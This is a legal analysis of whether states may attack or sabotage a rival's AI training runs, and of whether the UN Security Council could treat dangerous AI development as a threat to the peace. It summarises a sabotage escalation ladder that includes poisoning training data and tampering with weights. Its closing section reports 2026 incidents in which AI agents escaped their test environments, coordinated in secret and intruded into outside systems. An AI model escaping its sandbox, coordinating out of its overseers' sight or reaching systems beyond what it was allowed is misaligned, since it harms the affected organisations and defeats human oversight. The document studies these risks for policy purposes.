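In the AI version of this case, A has a data center instead of centrifuges. A is training an AI model there, using thousands of chips to adjust the model's numerical settings, called weights, over weeks or months until the model performs well. B believes the finished model could design biological weapons or escape its developers' control.

The first obstacle is that A has used no force. Buchan (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* that force requires a weapon and harmful effects. Physical damage to people or property clearly qualifies as a harmful effect, and a growing number of states would include serious damage to computer systems. A training run in A has no such effects in B.

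The training run also isn't aimed at anyone. In a 2003 case about American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, the International Court of Justice asked whether Iran had aimed at American ships in particular. A will probably want its general-purpose model for medicine, software and other ordinary uses.

AI development also has no moment when an attack begins. A missile attack begins with a launch, and uranium passes through measurable levels of enrichment before it can be used in a bomb. AI developers often cannot predict what a model will be able to do, and may discover a dangerous ability only after releasing the model. If the developer is a private company, B must also connect the company's conduct to A's government, which Uganda failed to do with the rebels in Congo.

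Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American lawyers, consider China's development of AI in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*. Although they are open to sabotage, they conclude that this development is "extremely unlikely" to be an imminent armed attack on the United States or a use of force against it, so self-defense is not available.

The legal position changes once an AI system does harm. If A's AI shuts down B's hospitals and power grid, B may well have suffered an armed attack. Buchan asks whether it matters that nobody in A intended the harm, and gives the example of a drone that A sends to its own border but that kills someone in a third country by mistake. Past cases rarely raised this question because missile strikes are usually intentional. The answer could decide whether harm by an escaped AI system counts as an attack by A or as an accident. Either way,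 B would be responding to what the system did, long after its training ended.

### The argument for acting before an attack is imminent

The best contrary argument applies the last-window idea to the data center. During training, the dangerous system sits in one building or a few. Afterwards, anyone who has the weights can copy them onto ordinary drives, and no air raid will destroy every copy. An AI system could also attack faster than any government could respond, so B might never see the moment when the *Caroline* test would allow it to act.

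B cannot rely on A's good intentions either. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argues that a rival's superintelligence would endanger its competitors' survival even if the rival kept control of it. If the rival lost control, everyone's survival would be in danger. Superintelligence here means AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The paper does not present this as a legal argument, but a lawyer for B could use it to say that A's intentions hardly matter.

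Governments and lawyers have also been loosening the imminence requirement for other reasons. In 2002 the Bush administration said that imminence should be adapted to terrorists and hostile states that attack without warning. Ten years later Daniel Bethlehem, a former British government lawyer, proposed judging imminence by several factors, including the likely scale of the attack and whether there would be another chance to stop it. He added that a state need not know where an attack will fall or exactly what form it will take. The British government adopted much of this approach in 2017. It helps B considerably, because B cannot identify the target or time of an attack.

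Bethlehem's argument does not remove the requirement of an attack. He was writing about armed groups that had attacked before and were planning to do so again, so the uncertainty was about time and place. When state A starts a training run, state B does not know whether anyone will ever attack. An argument that A's success endangers B whatever A intends would also justify bombing any rival that was pulling ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and deterrence held, though nobody could have been sure at the time that it would.

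In *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, Grimal and Pollard make the boldest proposal, which would allow force against a grave threat that is latent and not imminent. They write about AI as the judge of threats and do not discuss attacks on AI projects. They imagine a military AI system that detects in 2021 a threat that may materialize in 2029. A human lawyer would say that force in 2021 cannot be a last resort with eight years left. They answer that the system could calculate every move in between, as a chess engine does, and apply the last-resort test as it would stand in 2029. The system would also have to weigh the aftermath of war, and could act early only where doing so was likely to cause less harm.

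They call this highly provocative and accept that current law does not generally allow it. The chess comparison is the weak part of the argument. Chess players can see the whole board and know every legal move, but B cannot see into A's data center, and A's own engineers cannot fully predict what their model will do. A would presumably have its own forecasting system, which might calculate that B was about to strike.

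### Mutual sabotage as a strategy

Hendrycks and colleagues propose using deterrence to prevent a race to superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower dared launch a nuclear attack because the other would destroy it in return. Under MAIM, any state that seeks a monopoly on superintelligence must expect its rivals to disable the project before it is finished. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the leading AI powers are already in this position, and they want governments to make the deterrence stable.

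*Superintelligence Strategy* arranges the possible actions as an escalation ladder. The first step is spying on developers' communications, followed by covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data, tampering with weights, or causing chips to fail more often. Small acts of sabotage are hard to detect because training runs are unpredictable even without interference. The next steps are open cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or power supply, then physical attacks on the building, which the paper describes as probably unnecessary, and finally wider hostilities or threats against other assets.

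Much of their advice is about keeping escalation from leading to war. Governments should make the steps of escalation clear to one another, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of something larger. They should build large data centers away from cities and stop smugglers from supplying chips to extremists. Governments should also use inspections to distinguish projects that threaten rivals from data centers that only serve consumers, and the threat of sabotage would give them leverage to demand those inspections.

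Hendrycks and colleagues claim no legal basis for any of this. They do not argue that a rival's training run is an armed attack or that Article 51 permits a response to it. In their own list of questions and answers, they write that they do not advocate attacking other countries' AI facilities and that they are analyzing a dynamic between major powers, as strategists once analyzed nuclear deterrence.

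The nuclear comparison is weaker in law than in strategy. A state that retaliates after a nuclear strike has suffered an armed attack, so Article 51 applies, whatever one thinks of the weapons it uses. Bombing a data center to stop a training run, by contrast, would mean striking first. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that a threat of force is unlawful if carrying it out would be, so publicly warning a rival that its data centers will be bombed could break the Charter even if the threat is never carried out.

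The lower rungs are more likely to be lawful, because a state has to justify an act as self-defense only if it uses force. Corn and Jensen think that poisoning a rival's training data would probably not amount to force. It could still violate the rule against intervention if its purpose were to coerce the other state in matters that are its own to decide, though they believe a carefully designed operation might avoid this too. They argue that such operations may fall outside the prohibitions, and claim no special right to stop dangerous AI. In the Lieber Institute summary, they also doubt that the United States could justify sabotage as a countermeasure, meaning an otherwise unlawful response to another state's unlawful act, because AI research is not normally unlawful.

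That gap may be narrowing. Buchan writes that cyber operations that impair computer systems, or alter or delete data, can count as a use of force, and that more states now take this view. Corrupting the weights of a model that cost billions to train would be an obvious candidate. If this view prevails, most actions more severe than espionage could need a justification that the states taking them do not have.

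The strategy also undercuts the last-window argument. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states cannot realistically shield a giant data center, because burying one would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and would still leave it open to hackers, insiders and sabotage during construction. If they are right, B would have time to take its evidence to the Council before acting, because its chance to stop A's project would not soon disappear, as it does when centrifuges are moved under a mountain.

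## The case that the Council may not legislate for all states

If B takes its evidence to the Council, it may ask for more than an order to A. It may want the Council to require every government to outlaw the dangerous activity, so that nobody can build the next plant in secret. The Council imposed similar requirements in Resolution 1540, which placed general duties on all states indefinitely. Lawyers call such a text a legislative resolution, and some of them, along with many governments, believe the Charter does not allow the Council to adopt one.

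Their case is clearest for a fourth state, D, which has no nuclear industry and no quarrel with A or B. D normally takes on general rules through treaties. Its diplomats help write them, its parliament can refuse to ratify them, and most arms treaties let it withdraw later. Under a legislative resolution, fifteen governments write the rule, D's parliament must pass the required laws, and D has no right to withdraw.

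### The objections of April 2004

The Council held an open debate on 22 April 2004, six days before it voted on Resolution 1540, at the request of six governments that were not Council members. In the morning session, the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), Cuba's delegate said that nobody may impose legal obligations on states without their participation and their "sovereign acceptance", which they give by signing and ratifying treaties. Indonesia agreed that states can take on legal obligations only voluntarily. Iran's delegate said the Charter did not authorize the Council "to act as a global legislature".

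In the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting (Resumption 1)* (2004), Egypt's delegate said that because the Council's work is temporary and immediate, it is hard for the Council to design lasting arrangements. He wanted the Council to deal with the matter only until states had concluded a treaty.

Other objections concerned who would make the law. Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, argued that a body in which five states keep nuclear weapons and can veto any action was not the right body to oversee non-proliferation or disarmament. Iran dismissed the draft's single reference to disarmament as cosmetic, and Cuba pointed out that the main sponsor, the United States, was developing new nuclear weapons. Pakistan had its own reasons to resist Council oversight, since it had nuclear weapons outside the treaty and had just exposed Khan's network. But Indonesia, which has no nuclear weapons, also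 called the draft one-sided because it addressed the spread of these weapons and ignored their elimination.

India accepted that the danger of terrorists acquiring weapons of mass destruction was urgent and that a treaty might take years. Its delegate worried that the Council was both defining the rules and supervising how states carried them out, and asked "who will monitor the monitors?" He thought law-making under Chapter VII could upset the Charter's balance between the Council and the General Assembly, where every state has a vote. India had already sponsored two Assembly resolutions on keeping these weapons from terrorists, both adopted by consensus. That route was more representative, but Assembly resolutions of that kind are only recommendations.

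India also said it would not accept outside norms on matters that belonged to its parliament. Brazil wanted the text to respect the independence of national congresses. South Africa feared that the duties could affect hospitals, universities and veterinary clinics without a precise list of controlled items.

Akram was less successful in basing the objection on Article 39. He said the danger of private groups acquiring these weapons "may be real, but it is not imminent" and was therefore no threat to the peace. But Article 39 does not require imminence, which is a test for self-defense.

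Mexico worried about the precedent for "other new issues on the world agenda". That worry applies directly to artificial intelligence, though hardly anyone in the chamber is likely to have had it in mind.

The sponsors replied that only the Council could act quickly enough. Britain's delegate said the world should not be "held hostage" to uncertainty over how long a treaty would take or whether governments would agree on one. Singapore, a small and densely populated country, said a treaty would be ideal but time was short. France stressed that the Council would set the goals and leave each state to choose its own penalties and regulations.

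Several governments took a middle position that proved more influential than either extreme. Algeria said the Charter clearly gave the Council no mandate to legislate, but that the Council could fill this gap as an exception. Switzerland found such a role acceptable "only in exceptional circumstances and in response to an urgent need", and wanted the Council to treat the rules as provisional and review them. New Zealand called the resolution a stopgap.

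### Resolution 1373 and the legal argument

The Council had done something similar once before, in Resolution 1373, which it adopted on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington. In it, the Council declared that any act of international terrorism is a threat to peace and ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them refuge. Many of these duties came from a 1999 convention on the financing of terrorism, which was not yet in force and which only four states had joined by the time of the attacks. The Council therefore bound all states to rules that almost none of them had ratified.

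Soon after the Council adopted Resolution 1373, Costa Rica told the General Assembly that the Council had legislated for the first time. The American lawyer Paul Szasz developed the point in *The Security Council Starts Legislating* (2002). Earlier Chapter VII resolutions had also bound all states, for instance to stop trading with Iraq, but only to discipline a particular country. Resolution 1373 gave orders to every state without targeting a particular country, and set no date or condition for ending them. Szasz welcomed this and thought the Council could serve the world well with the new power if it used it prudently.

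Lawyers still disagree about which resolutions count as legislation. Marschik (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislator*, notes that in the 1990s the Council had already governed territories, drawn a border and set up war crimes courts, but that each act responded to a conflict in a particular place. Hou (2023) includes the later resolutions against migrant smuggling among the legislative ones, but these are doubtful examples because the main one concerned boats on the high seas off Libya.

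Matthew Happold argued in 2003 that the Council had exceeded its powers in Resolution 1373. On his reading, Chapter VII lets the Council respond to a specific situation or specific conduct. The resolution instead set general and abstract rules against terrorism with no end date, which the Charter leaves to states and their treaties. Daniel Joyner, an American specialist in non-proliferation law, made a similar criticism of Resolution 1540. He saw the Council as an executive body with police powers and thought its founders had never meant it to write the law it enforced.

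The history of the Charter gives this argument considerable support. At the founding conference in San Francisco in 1945, the Philippines proposed giving the General Assembly power to enact binding rules of international law, and the other delegations rejected the proposal by 26 votes to 1. Under Article 13, the Assembly may only encourage the development of international law through studies and recommendations. It would be odd if the delegations had refused the power to legislate to the body in which every state votes but given it, without saying so, to the Council, which then had eleven members.

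Article 26 is even closer to the subject of Resolution 1540. It makes the Council responsible for drawing up plans to regulate armaments, but these are "to be submitted to the Members". An objector can conclude that the founders considered general arms rules and required the members' agreement to them. The defenders' best answer is that Article 26 concerns the size of national arsenals in ordinary times, whereas Resolution 1540 concerns dangerous materials reaching private hands. This answer is adequate for the resolution's first two duties but weaker for the third, on domestic controls, which also restricts sales to foreign governments.

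Defenders of legislative resolutions rely on the broad wording of Articles 39 and 41 and on member states' promise in Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions. Objectors reply that states promised to obey the Council's orders when it polices crises, and that this promise does not oblige them to accept new criminal laws. The wording of the Charter does not resolve this disagreement.

The best-known defense of Council legislation is Talmon (2005), *The Security Council as World Legislature*. Talmon treats duties as legislation when they are general and abstract, and he accepts that the Council may impose them because a threat to the peace can itself be general and abstract. But he requires the rules to serve international peace and to be necessary and proportionate to the danger. He also thought they would work only if most member states supported them. He quotes a prediction from the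 time that the Council would need to legislate more and more, but that prediction has been wrong so far.

Happold and Joyner's distinction between policing and legislating is less sharp than their argument requires. When the Council ordered all states to freeze certain Iranian assets, banks in other states had new duties, and their governments probably needed new regulations. Those states could at least see who the target was and what Iran had to do for the duties to end. Under Resolution 1540 they cannot know this, because the danger is permanent. The objection is therefore strongest against rules with no end.

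### What courts have said about limits

The fullest judicial discussion of Article 39 came from a criminal case. In 1993 the Council created a tribunal to try war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. Its first defendant, Duško Tadić, argued that the Council had no power to set up a court. The trial judges declined to examine the question, but in October 1995 the tribunal's Appeals Chamber decided that it had the power to do so.

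The appeal judges reasoned that every court must be able to decide whether it has jurisdiction, and that a tribunal whose creation was unlawful would have none. They claimed no general power to review the Council, and would examine its decision to create the tribunal only as far as their own jurisdiction depended on it. One of them, Li Haopei, disagreed because he thought the tribunal should not review a Council resolution at all.

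The judges said that Article 39 gives the Council wide discretion to decide that a threat to the peace exists, but not a "totally unfettered discretion", because the Council has to stay within the purposes and principles of the Charter. The Charter does not place the Council above the law. The judges did not have to define the limits of this discretion, because there was a war in the former Yugoslavia. They added that even a purely internal war would qualify as a threat to the peace, given the Council's settled practice and the general understanding of UN members.

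Tadić also pointed out that Article 41 does not mention courts. The judges answered that the article's list of measures is only illustrative and that a measure need only avoid armed force. That answer helps the defenders of Resolution 1540, since a duty to pass export laws does not involve force either.

His last argument was that only a legislature can establish a court by law. The judges replied that the UN has no legislature, and that no international body has formal power to enact laws directly binding on those subject to international law. Objectors to Resolution 1540 can quote this remark, but the judges made it to explain why a test designed for national parliaments makes no sense at the UN. They upheld the tribunal as a lawful exercise of the Council's power to take binding decisions. The case concerned one court for one war, so they did not decide whether the Council may impose general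 rules that are not tied to a particular conflict.

In its 1971 Namibia opinion, the International Court of Justice said that it has no power of judicial review over UN organs, but it considered the objections to their resolutions because it needed to do so to answer the question before it. Judge Gerald Fitzmaurice wrote in dissent that the Council was set up to keep the peace, not to change the world order, and critics of legislative resolutions have quoted him ever since.

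In 1992 Libya asked the International Court of Justice to protect it from British and American pressure to surrender two men suspected of bombing an airliner over the Scottish town of Lockerbie. Libya relied on a treaty that let it try the suspects itself. Three days after the hearings ended, the Council ordered Libya to comply and imposed sanctions. The court refused Libya's request by eleven votes to five, because under Article 103 of the UN Charter the duty to obey the Council appeared to prevail over the treaty. It added that it was not yet ruling on the legal effect of the Council's resolution, and the parties withdrew the case in 2003 before it did.

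European courts have gone further by overturning measures that implemented Council sanctions, though on different grounds. The Council had ordered states to freeze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman it listed as a supporter of al-Qaeda. On 3 September 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the European regulation that froze his assets, because Kadi had not been told the evidence against him or given a fair chance to contest it. In January 2010 the UK Supreme Court struck down British orders that implemented similar measures, ruling that the government had needed clearer authority from Parliament.

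Gordon argues in *The United Nations Security Council and the Emerging Crisis of Legitimacy* that such rulings support the charge that the Council has overreached. They support it only in part, because the judges in Luxembourg tested a European regulation against European rights, said expressly that they were not reviewing the Council's resolution, and did not ask whether terrorism was a threat to the peace. But the rulings did affect the Council, which in December 2009 created an ombudsperson to examine requests from people who wanted to be removed from the al-Qaeda list.

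### Who could review a finding

If the Council found a technology to be a threat to the peace, a state that thought the finding absurd could not sue the Council, since only states can be parties to cases before the International Court of Justice. It could sue another state that enforced the resolution against it, if both had accepted the court's jurisdiction, and the judges might then consider the resolution's validity in deciding that case. It could also persuade the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, to ask the court for an advisory opinion. The opinion would not be binding, and the Assembly has never asked for one on Resolution 1373 or 1540.

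D's judges could refuse to apply the law D passed to carry out the resolution, as the European judges did. That might protect a person or a company, but D would still owe its duty to the UN. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst conclude that everyone has to treat a resolution as valid unless the International Court agrees to hear a case and is willing to judge the Council's actions.

A group of states can also stop obeying the Council. In June 1998 African leaders announced that their countries would stop observing the sanctions on Libya unless the United States and Britain agreed to a trial in a neutral country. Within three months the two governments accepted a trial in the Netherlands. This worked because dozens of governments acted together against sanctions that had lost much of their support. A single small state that tried it would only put itself in breach of the Charter.

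The Council could withdraw a finding, but any permanent member could veto the withdrawal. A parliament can repeal a law with the same majority that passed it, but the duties in Resolution 1540 would remain if fourteen Council members voted to end them and one permanent member voted against. This is probably the most serious practical objection to a similar resolution on dangerous AI development, because any one of the five permanent members could keep it in force after most of the Council had stopped supporting it.

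### Whether governments have accepted the power

The usual reply is that practice has settled the question. All fifteen Council members voted for Resolution 1540, including Pakistan, Algeria, Brazil and the Philippines, which had expressed reservations six days earlier. Nearly all UN members have since reported to the resolution's committee. Under the law of treaties, later practice counts in interpreting a treaty if it shows that the parties agree on what it means. This is how a permanent member's abstention came not to count as a veto, despite the Charter's wording.

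Explaining its vote for Resolution 1540, Pakistan said it shared "the general view" that the Council "cannot legislate for the world", according to the Pakistan Mission to the UN's *Security Council Resolution on Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*. It could support the text because the sponsors had assured everyone that the resolution was filling a gap and left the content of the laws to each state. Its vote is therefore poor evidence that it accepted a general power to legislate, though it is good evidence that it accepted Resolution 1540.

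Reports are also weak evidence of consent. A government that believes the resolution exceeds the Council's powers may still send one because the Council asked for it, or to avoid an argument with Washington. Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* describes a February 2007 debate in which Indonesia was still uneasy about the Council's legislative role and Cuba complained of "deliberately ambiguous provisions". South Africa, Peru, El Salvador and others said that reporting was hard for small states. But most governments in the debate asked for more reporting or more help, and showed little interest in reopening the question of the Council's powers.

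Later resolutions give the defenders somewhat more support. In September 2014 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2178, which ordered all states to make it a crime to travel abroad for terrorism. In 2017 it adopted Resolution 2396, which required them to collect airline passenger data. Both continue the line that began with Resolution 1373, so governments seem to have accepted general duties about terrorism and about keeping weapons from private groups. That acceptance is difficult to extend to a new subject.

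*"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council* (Wang, 2025) finds that the Council has largely stopped adopting resolutions that legislate for all states in the past decade, partly because it learned from the trouble over Resolution 1540. Two rival drafts on weapons in outer space failed in the spring of 2024. Wang concludes that the existing resolutions misuse the Council's power but remain binding. These conclusions are compatible because, even in most national systems, people have to obey an act that misuses a power until a court annuls it. No court can annul a UN resolution, so states go on obeying.

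### What a general resolution would need

The governments that accepted Resolution 1540 as an exception said fairly clearly what made it acceptable. A new general resolution would have a reasonable chance against the objections if it met these conditions:

- The Council should expressly determine that the danger is a threat to the peace and explain why, so that judges who asked whether the finding stayed within the Charter's purposes would have something to examine.
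- The sponsors should be able to show that no treaty covers the danger and that negotiating one would take too long.
- The duties should go no further than the danger requires and should name a result, leaving each parliament to write its own law. Precise lists of controlled items would answer South Africa's worry about hospitals and universities.
- The permanent members should carry the same burden as everyone else. Resolution 1540 applies to all states on paper, but the five kept their own arsenals, and that did more than any legal point to make the text look unfair.
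- Governments outside the Council should formally see the draft much earlier than they did in 2004.
- The Council alone should decide what follows from non-compliance. Switzerland insisted in 2004 that states must not read the reference to Chapter VII as permission for unilateral sanctions.
- People and companies who lose rights under the new laws should be able to go to court in their own country, as Sweden asked in 2004. Judges who had Kadi in mind would look for this.
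- The duties should expire on a fixed date unless the Council renews them, and the Council should ask states to negotiate a treaty in the meantime.

These conditions would not satisfy Cuba or Indonesia, which consider a duty without consent unlawful however carefully the Council drafts it. Resolution 1540 meets some of the conditions only in part, and it fails the last because its duties have no end date and only the committee's mandate expires. An expiry date would remove the worst feature of Council law-making, since a single permanent member could no longer keep a rule in force against everyone else's wishes. But that member could still end the rule by vetoing its renewal, so D and its neighbors would still need the treaty if they wanted the protection to last.

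## Whether dangerous AI development could be found a threat to the peace

Before the Council could impose rules on AI developers under Chapter VII, it would have to find that dangerous AI development threatens the peace, or at least imply it, as it did with Iran. The three views first divide on this point. People who want the Council to handle distant dangers need the finding because it lets the Council use its Chapter VII powers. People who would let B attack A's data center unilaterally need it much less, since a finding would not make a training run an armed attack. Opponents of Council law-making could accept a finding about one country's project but would resist one about AI development everywhere.

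### How far the Council has stretched the term

The Council has extended the idea of a threat to the peace from wars to weapons programs and terrorism. It has also considered disease and climate change, with uneven results.

In July 2000 the Council adopted Resolution 1308 on HIV/AIDS, its first resolution on a disease. The Council said the pandemic, if unchecked, "may pose a risk to stability and security", but did not call it a threat to the peace.

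The Council went further on 18 September 2014, in Resolution 2177, when it determined that the "unprecedented extent" of the Ebola outbreak in Africa "constitutes a threat to international peace and security". Ebola had by then killed more than 2,500 people, nearly all of them in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Liberia and Sierra Leone had come out of civil wars only about a decade earlier, UN peacekeepers were still in Liberia, and the Council feared that the epidemic would bring back unrest. The presidents of the three countries had asked the UN for help, and more than 130 governments co-sponsored the resolution. The Council did not cite Chapter VII or impose sanctions. It called on states to lift travel restrictions and send aid, so governments gave up very little by voting yes.

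The Council was more cautious about COVID-19, which killed far more people. The disease had killed more than 500,000 by 1 July 2020, when the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2532. The Council considered the pandemic "likely to endanger the maintenance of international peace and security", a phrase from Chapter VI that is weaker than a finding under Article 39. It demanded a ceasefire in the conflicts on its agenda, but only after the United States and China had quarreled for more than three months, mostly over whether to mention the World Health Organization. The number of deaths evidently did not determine the wording. A finding of a threat would also have raised the question of whose conduct had caused it, which China had good reason to avoid.

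The Council could not agree on climate change. On 13 December 2021, Russia vetoed a draft resolution by Ireland and Niger that would have made climate risks a regular part of the UN's work on preventing conflict. Twelve members voted for it, India joined Russia in voting against, and China abstained. The draft contained no sanctions, and more than 110 governments had co-sponsored it. Russia's ambassador argued that it would turn a scientific and economic question into a political one. India wanted to leave the matter to the UN's climate convention, to which nearly every state belongs. The Council had accepted narrower language in 2017, when it recognized that climate change was among the causes of instability around Lake Chad.

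The findings that succeeded shared three features. First, they followed events that outsiders could check, such as an epidemic or the use of sarin in the suburbs of Damascus. Even the general finding in Resolution 1540 came after the Tokyo nerve agent attack and the exposure of Khan's network. Second, the Council could explain how the danger might lead to violence, usually in a named region. Third, no permanent member expected others to use the finding against it. The climate draft did badly on the third, because Russia's economy depends largely on oil and gas and Russia could imagine the argument being turned against that industry. Russia vetoed the draft even though the science behind it was better than anything now available about AI escaping human control.

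| Danger | What had already happened | Who could check it | How the Council described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea's weapons, 2006 | A claimed nuclear test and several missile launches | Other governments, with seismic stations and air samples | "A clear threat" |
| Iran's enrichment, 2006 | Years of secret work, then resumed enrichment | IAEA inspectors, in part | "Proliferation risks" |
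| Ebola, 2014 | More than 2,500 deaths | Health agencies and laboratories | "Constitutes a threat" |
| COVID-19, 2020 | More than 500,000 deaths | Health agencies and laboratories | "Likely to endanger" the peace |
| AI agents entering outside systems, 2026 | Several intrusions | The companies involved and outside investigators | No finding |
| A planned AI training run | Nothing yet | Mainly the developer | No finding |

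### What the Council has done about AI

Britain convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Members also held informal sessions, including one on disinformation. Most early discussion was about what people might do with AI. Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that at the 2023 meeting China's delegate compared badly controlled AI to a "runaway horse", and the American delegate warned against using it for censorship and repression. China's ambassador also accused "a certain developed country" of obstructing other countries' technological development, according to the South China Morning Post.

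The American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, chaired the December 2024 meeting. According to VOA's *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Remains a Force for Good*, he said AI had the capacity to threaten international peace and security, and pointed to cyberattacks that are more destructive and harder to trace. His wording is close to Article 39's, but he was talking about hackers and repressive governments who use AI, and said little about the companies that build it. Zhang (2024) reported in *China's envoy* that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, again opposed "discriminatory barriers".

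On 24 September 2025 South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired an open debate on AI in the Security Council. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as the main event of South Korea's month in the presidency. On 31 December four of the Council's fifteen members, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece, issued a joint statement in which they recalled the Council's primary responsibility for peace and promised to "remain seized of the implications of AI to this mandate". As the Stimson Center points out, they took no position on how the world should govern AI, because UN members disagree about whether the Council should have any part in it.

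The meeting of 23 September 2026 was the first to concentrate on the safety of increasingly capable AI systems, including the danger of losing control of them, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. France, which called the meeting, argued that AI puts dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise within more people's reach. This argument gives the Council a reason to take up the subject because it ties AI to weapons that the Council has treated as a threat since 1992. A government can therefore accept it without believing that an AI system might escape its makers.

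Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, went further. He told the Council that "the dangers are real and imminent" and that it faced "an unprecedented threat" that none of its members could contain alone. He also said that AI companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but "offer no convincing technical solutions" (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, told members that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it poorly. Bengio probably did not mean "imminent" in the legal sense. The Council can make a finding without an imminent threat, but a government could quote him to justify attacking a data center.

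The United States rejected the conclusion that many speakers drew from these warnings. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said there was no reason to pause AI development "or to constrain it with new global governance structures", according to Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*. He also said, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand", and wanted the Council to limit itself to sharing good practice, as The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reported. He did not deny that AI carries risks, but disagreed about who should deal with them. He listed steps that Washington had taken on testing and cybersecurity, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*.

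China called for a consensus-based system of global governance as soon as possible, with technical standards and emergency measures, according to CNews' *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026). Fu Cong accused "certain major powers" of trying to preserve their technological superiority. The call does not necessarily mean that China would support Council action, because China has repeatedly complained at meetings about barriers to technology, and a finding under Article 39 is usually the first step toward such barriers. A consensus-based system would also need China's agreement.

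Russia said that people must keep control of AI but that each state should decide on the controls for itself, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. On this point Russia was closer to the United States than to France.

António Guterres, the Secretary-General, has been the most consistent advocate of a larger UN role. In September 2026 he named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality. On 24 November, at a debate on technology and conflict that Latvia had called, he told members that the Council has a "special duty" to keep competition over new technologies from destabilizing peace. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he asked for common baselines for the most advanced systems and for credible, independent oversight. But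 he expected other UN bodies to provide most of this. Under Article 99, he could go further and formally bring AI to the Council as a matter that may threaten the peace, as he did with the war in Gaza in December 2023.

As of 25 November 2026, none of these meetings is known to have led to a resolution, a presidential statement or a finding that AI development threatens the peace. The nearest texts are on other subjects. In October 2024 the Council adopted a presidential statement on scientific developments in general. According to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), members were due to adopt one on terrorism on 11 September 2026, after reportedly tense talks over its language on new technology. Even if that statement covered militants' use of AI, it would not be a finding about the people who develop AI.

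The Council has instead started to inform itself through a new informal expert group on technology, peace and security, which Latvia and Greece set up and which first met on 18 November 2026. But Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency* reports that Latvia's ambassador said at the start of November that the Council did not intend to write global rules for AI, which she regarded as the General Assembly's task. India made the same argument about the climate.

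The Assembly is divided too. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported that on 25 November an Assembly committee approved a draft on the UN's role in discussing civilian AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. Russia proposed the draft, and the United States and the European Union objected to it. If governments are this divided over a recommendation about civilian uses, a finding that could lead to sanctions will be much harder to agree on.

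### What the law would allow

Little in the Charter would prevent the Council from finding that dangerous AI development threatens the peace. A training run is not aimed at anyone, which weakens any claim of self-defense against it but would not rule out such a finding. The Council found that Ebola threatened the peace, although that outbreak was not aimed at anyone either.

It also makes little difference that private companies build most of the systems. The Council has found threats in the acts of terrorists and in the risk that smugglers will sell weapons technology. Another Center on International Cooperation paper, *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, notes that governments designed the Council to respond to identifiable actors and attributable conduct, and that AI often makes both hard to establish. This is a serious problem when the Council has to decide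 whom to punish, but a smaller one for the finding itself, since the Council can describe a situation as dangerous before establishing who is to blame.

State A could object that research in its own data center is a domestic matter, but the objection would fail once the Council had imposed measures under Chapter VII, just as it would for a hidden enrichment plant.

Judges might take seriously the limit from the Tadić case, that the Council's discretion must stay within the purposes and principles of the Charter. A finding that AI as such threatens the peace would be hard to defend, because it would cover translation software and cancer research. The Council would have to describe the danger more narrowly, for example as the development of systems that could cause mass harm across borders if people misused or lost control of them. That wording still leaves a great deal open, but "proliferation"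 was also imprecise when the Council first used it.

The Center on International Cooperation lists the meaning of AI for Article 39 among the subjects that "remain underdeveloped", and this is true of the Council's practice. But the Council found the Ebola outbreak in Africa a threat to international peace and security in September 2014, even though nobody had worked out beforehand when an epidemic qualifies as one.

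### The intrusions of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from their test environments during an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The agents had coordinated through an unauthorized message board, according to the UN's scientific panel, and Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over five days. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents were also involved in an incident in May at RubyGems, a software library. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached real outside systems during similar tests.

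On the day the Council met, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website in June and read public and non-public files. This incident matters most for the Council because a system from one country entered the computers of another country's government. Hugging Face and RubyGems are based in the United States, as OpenAI is, so the American authorities can treat the incidents there as a matter for their own police and courts.

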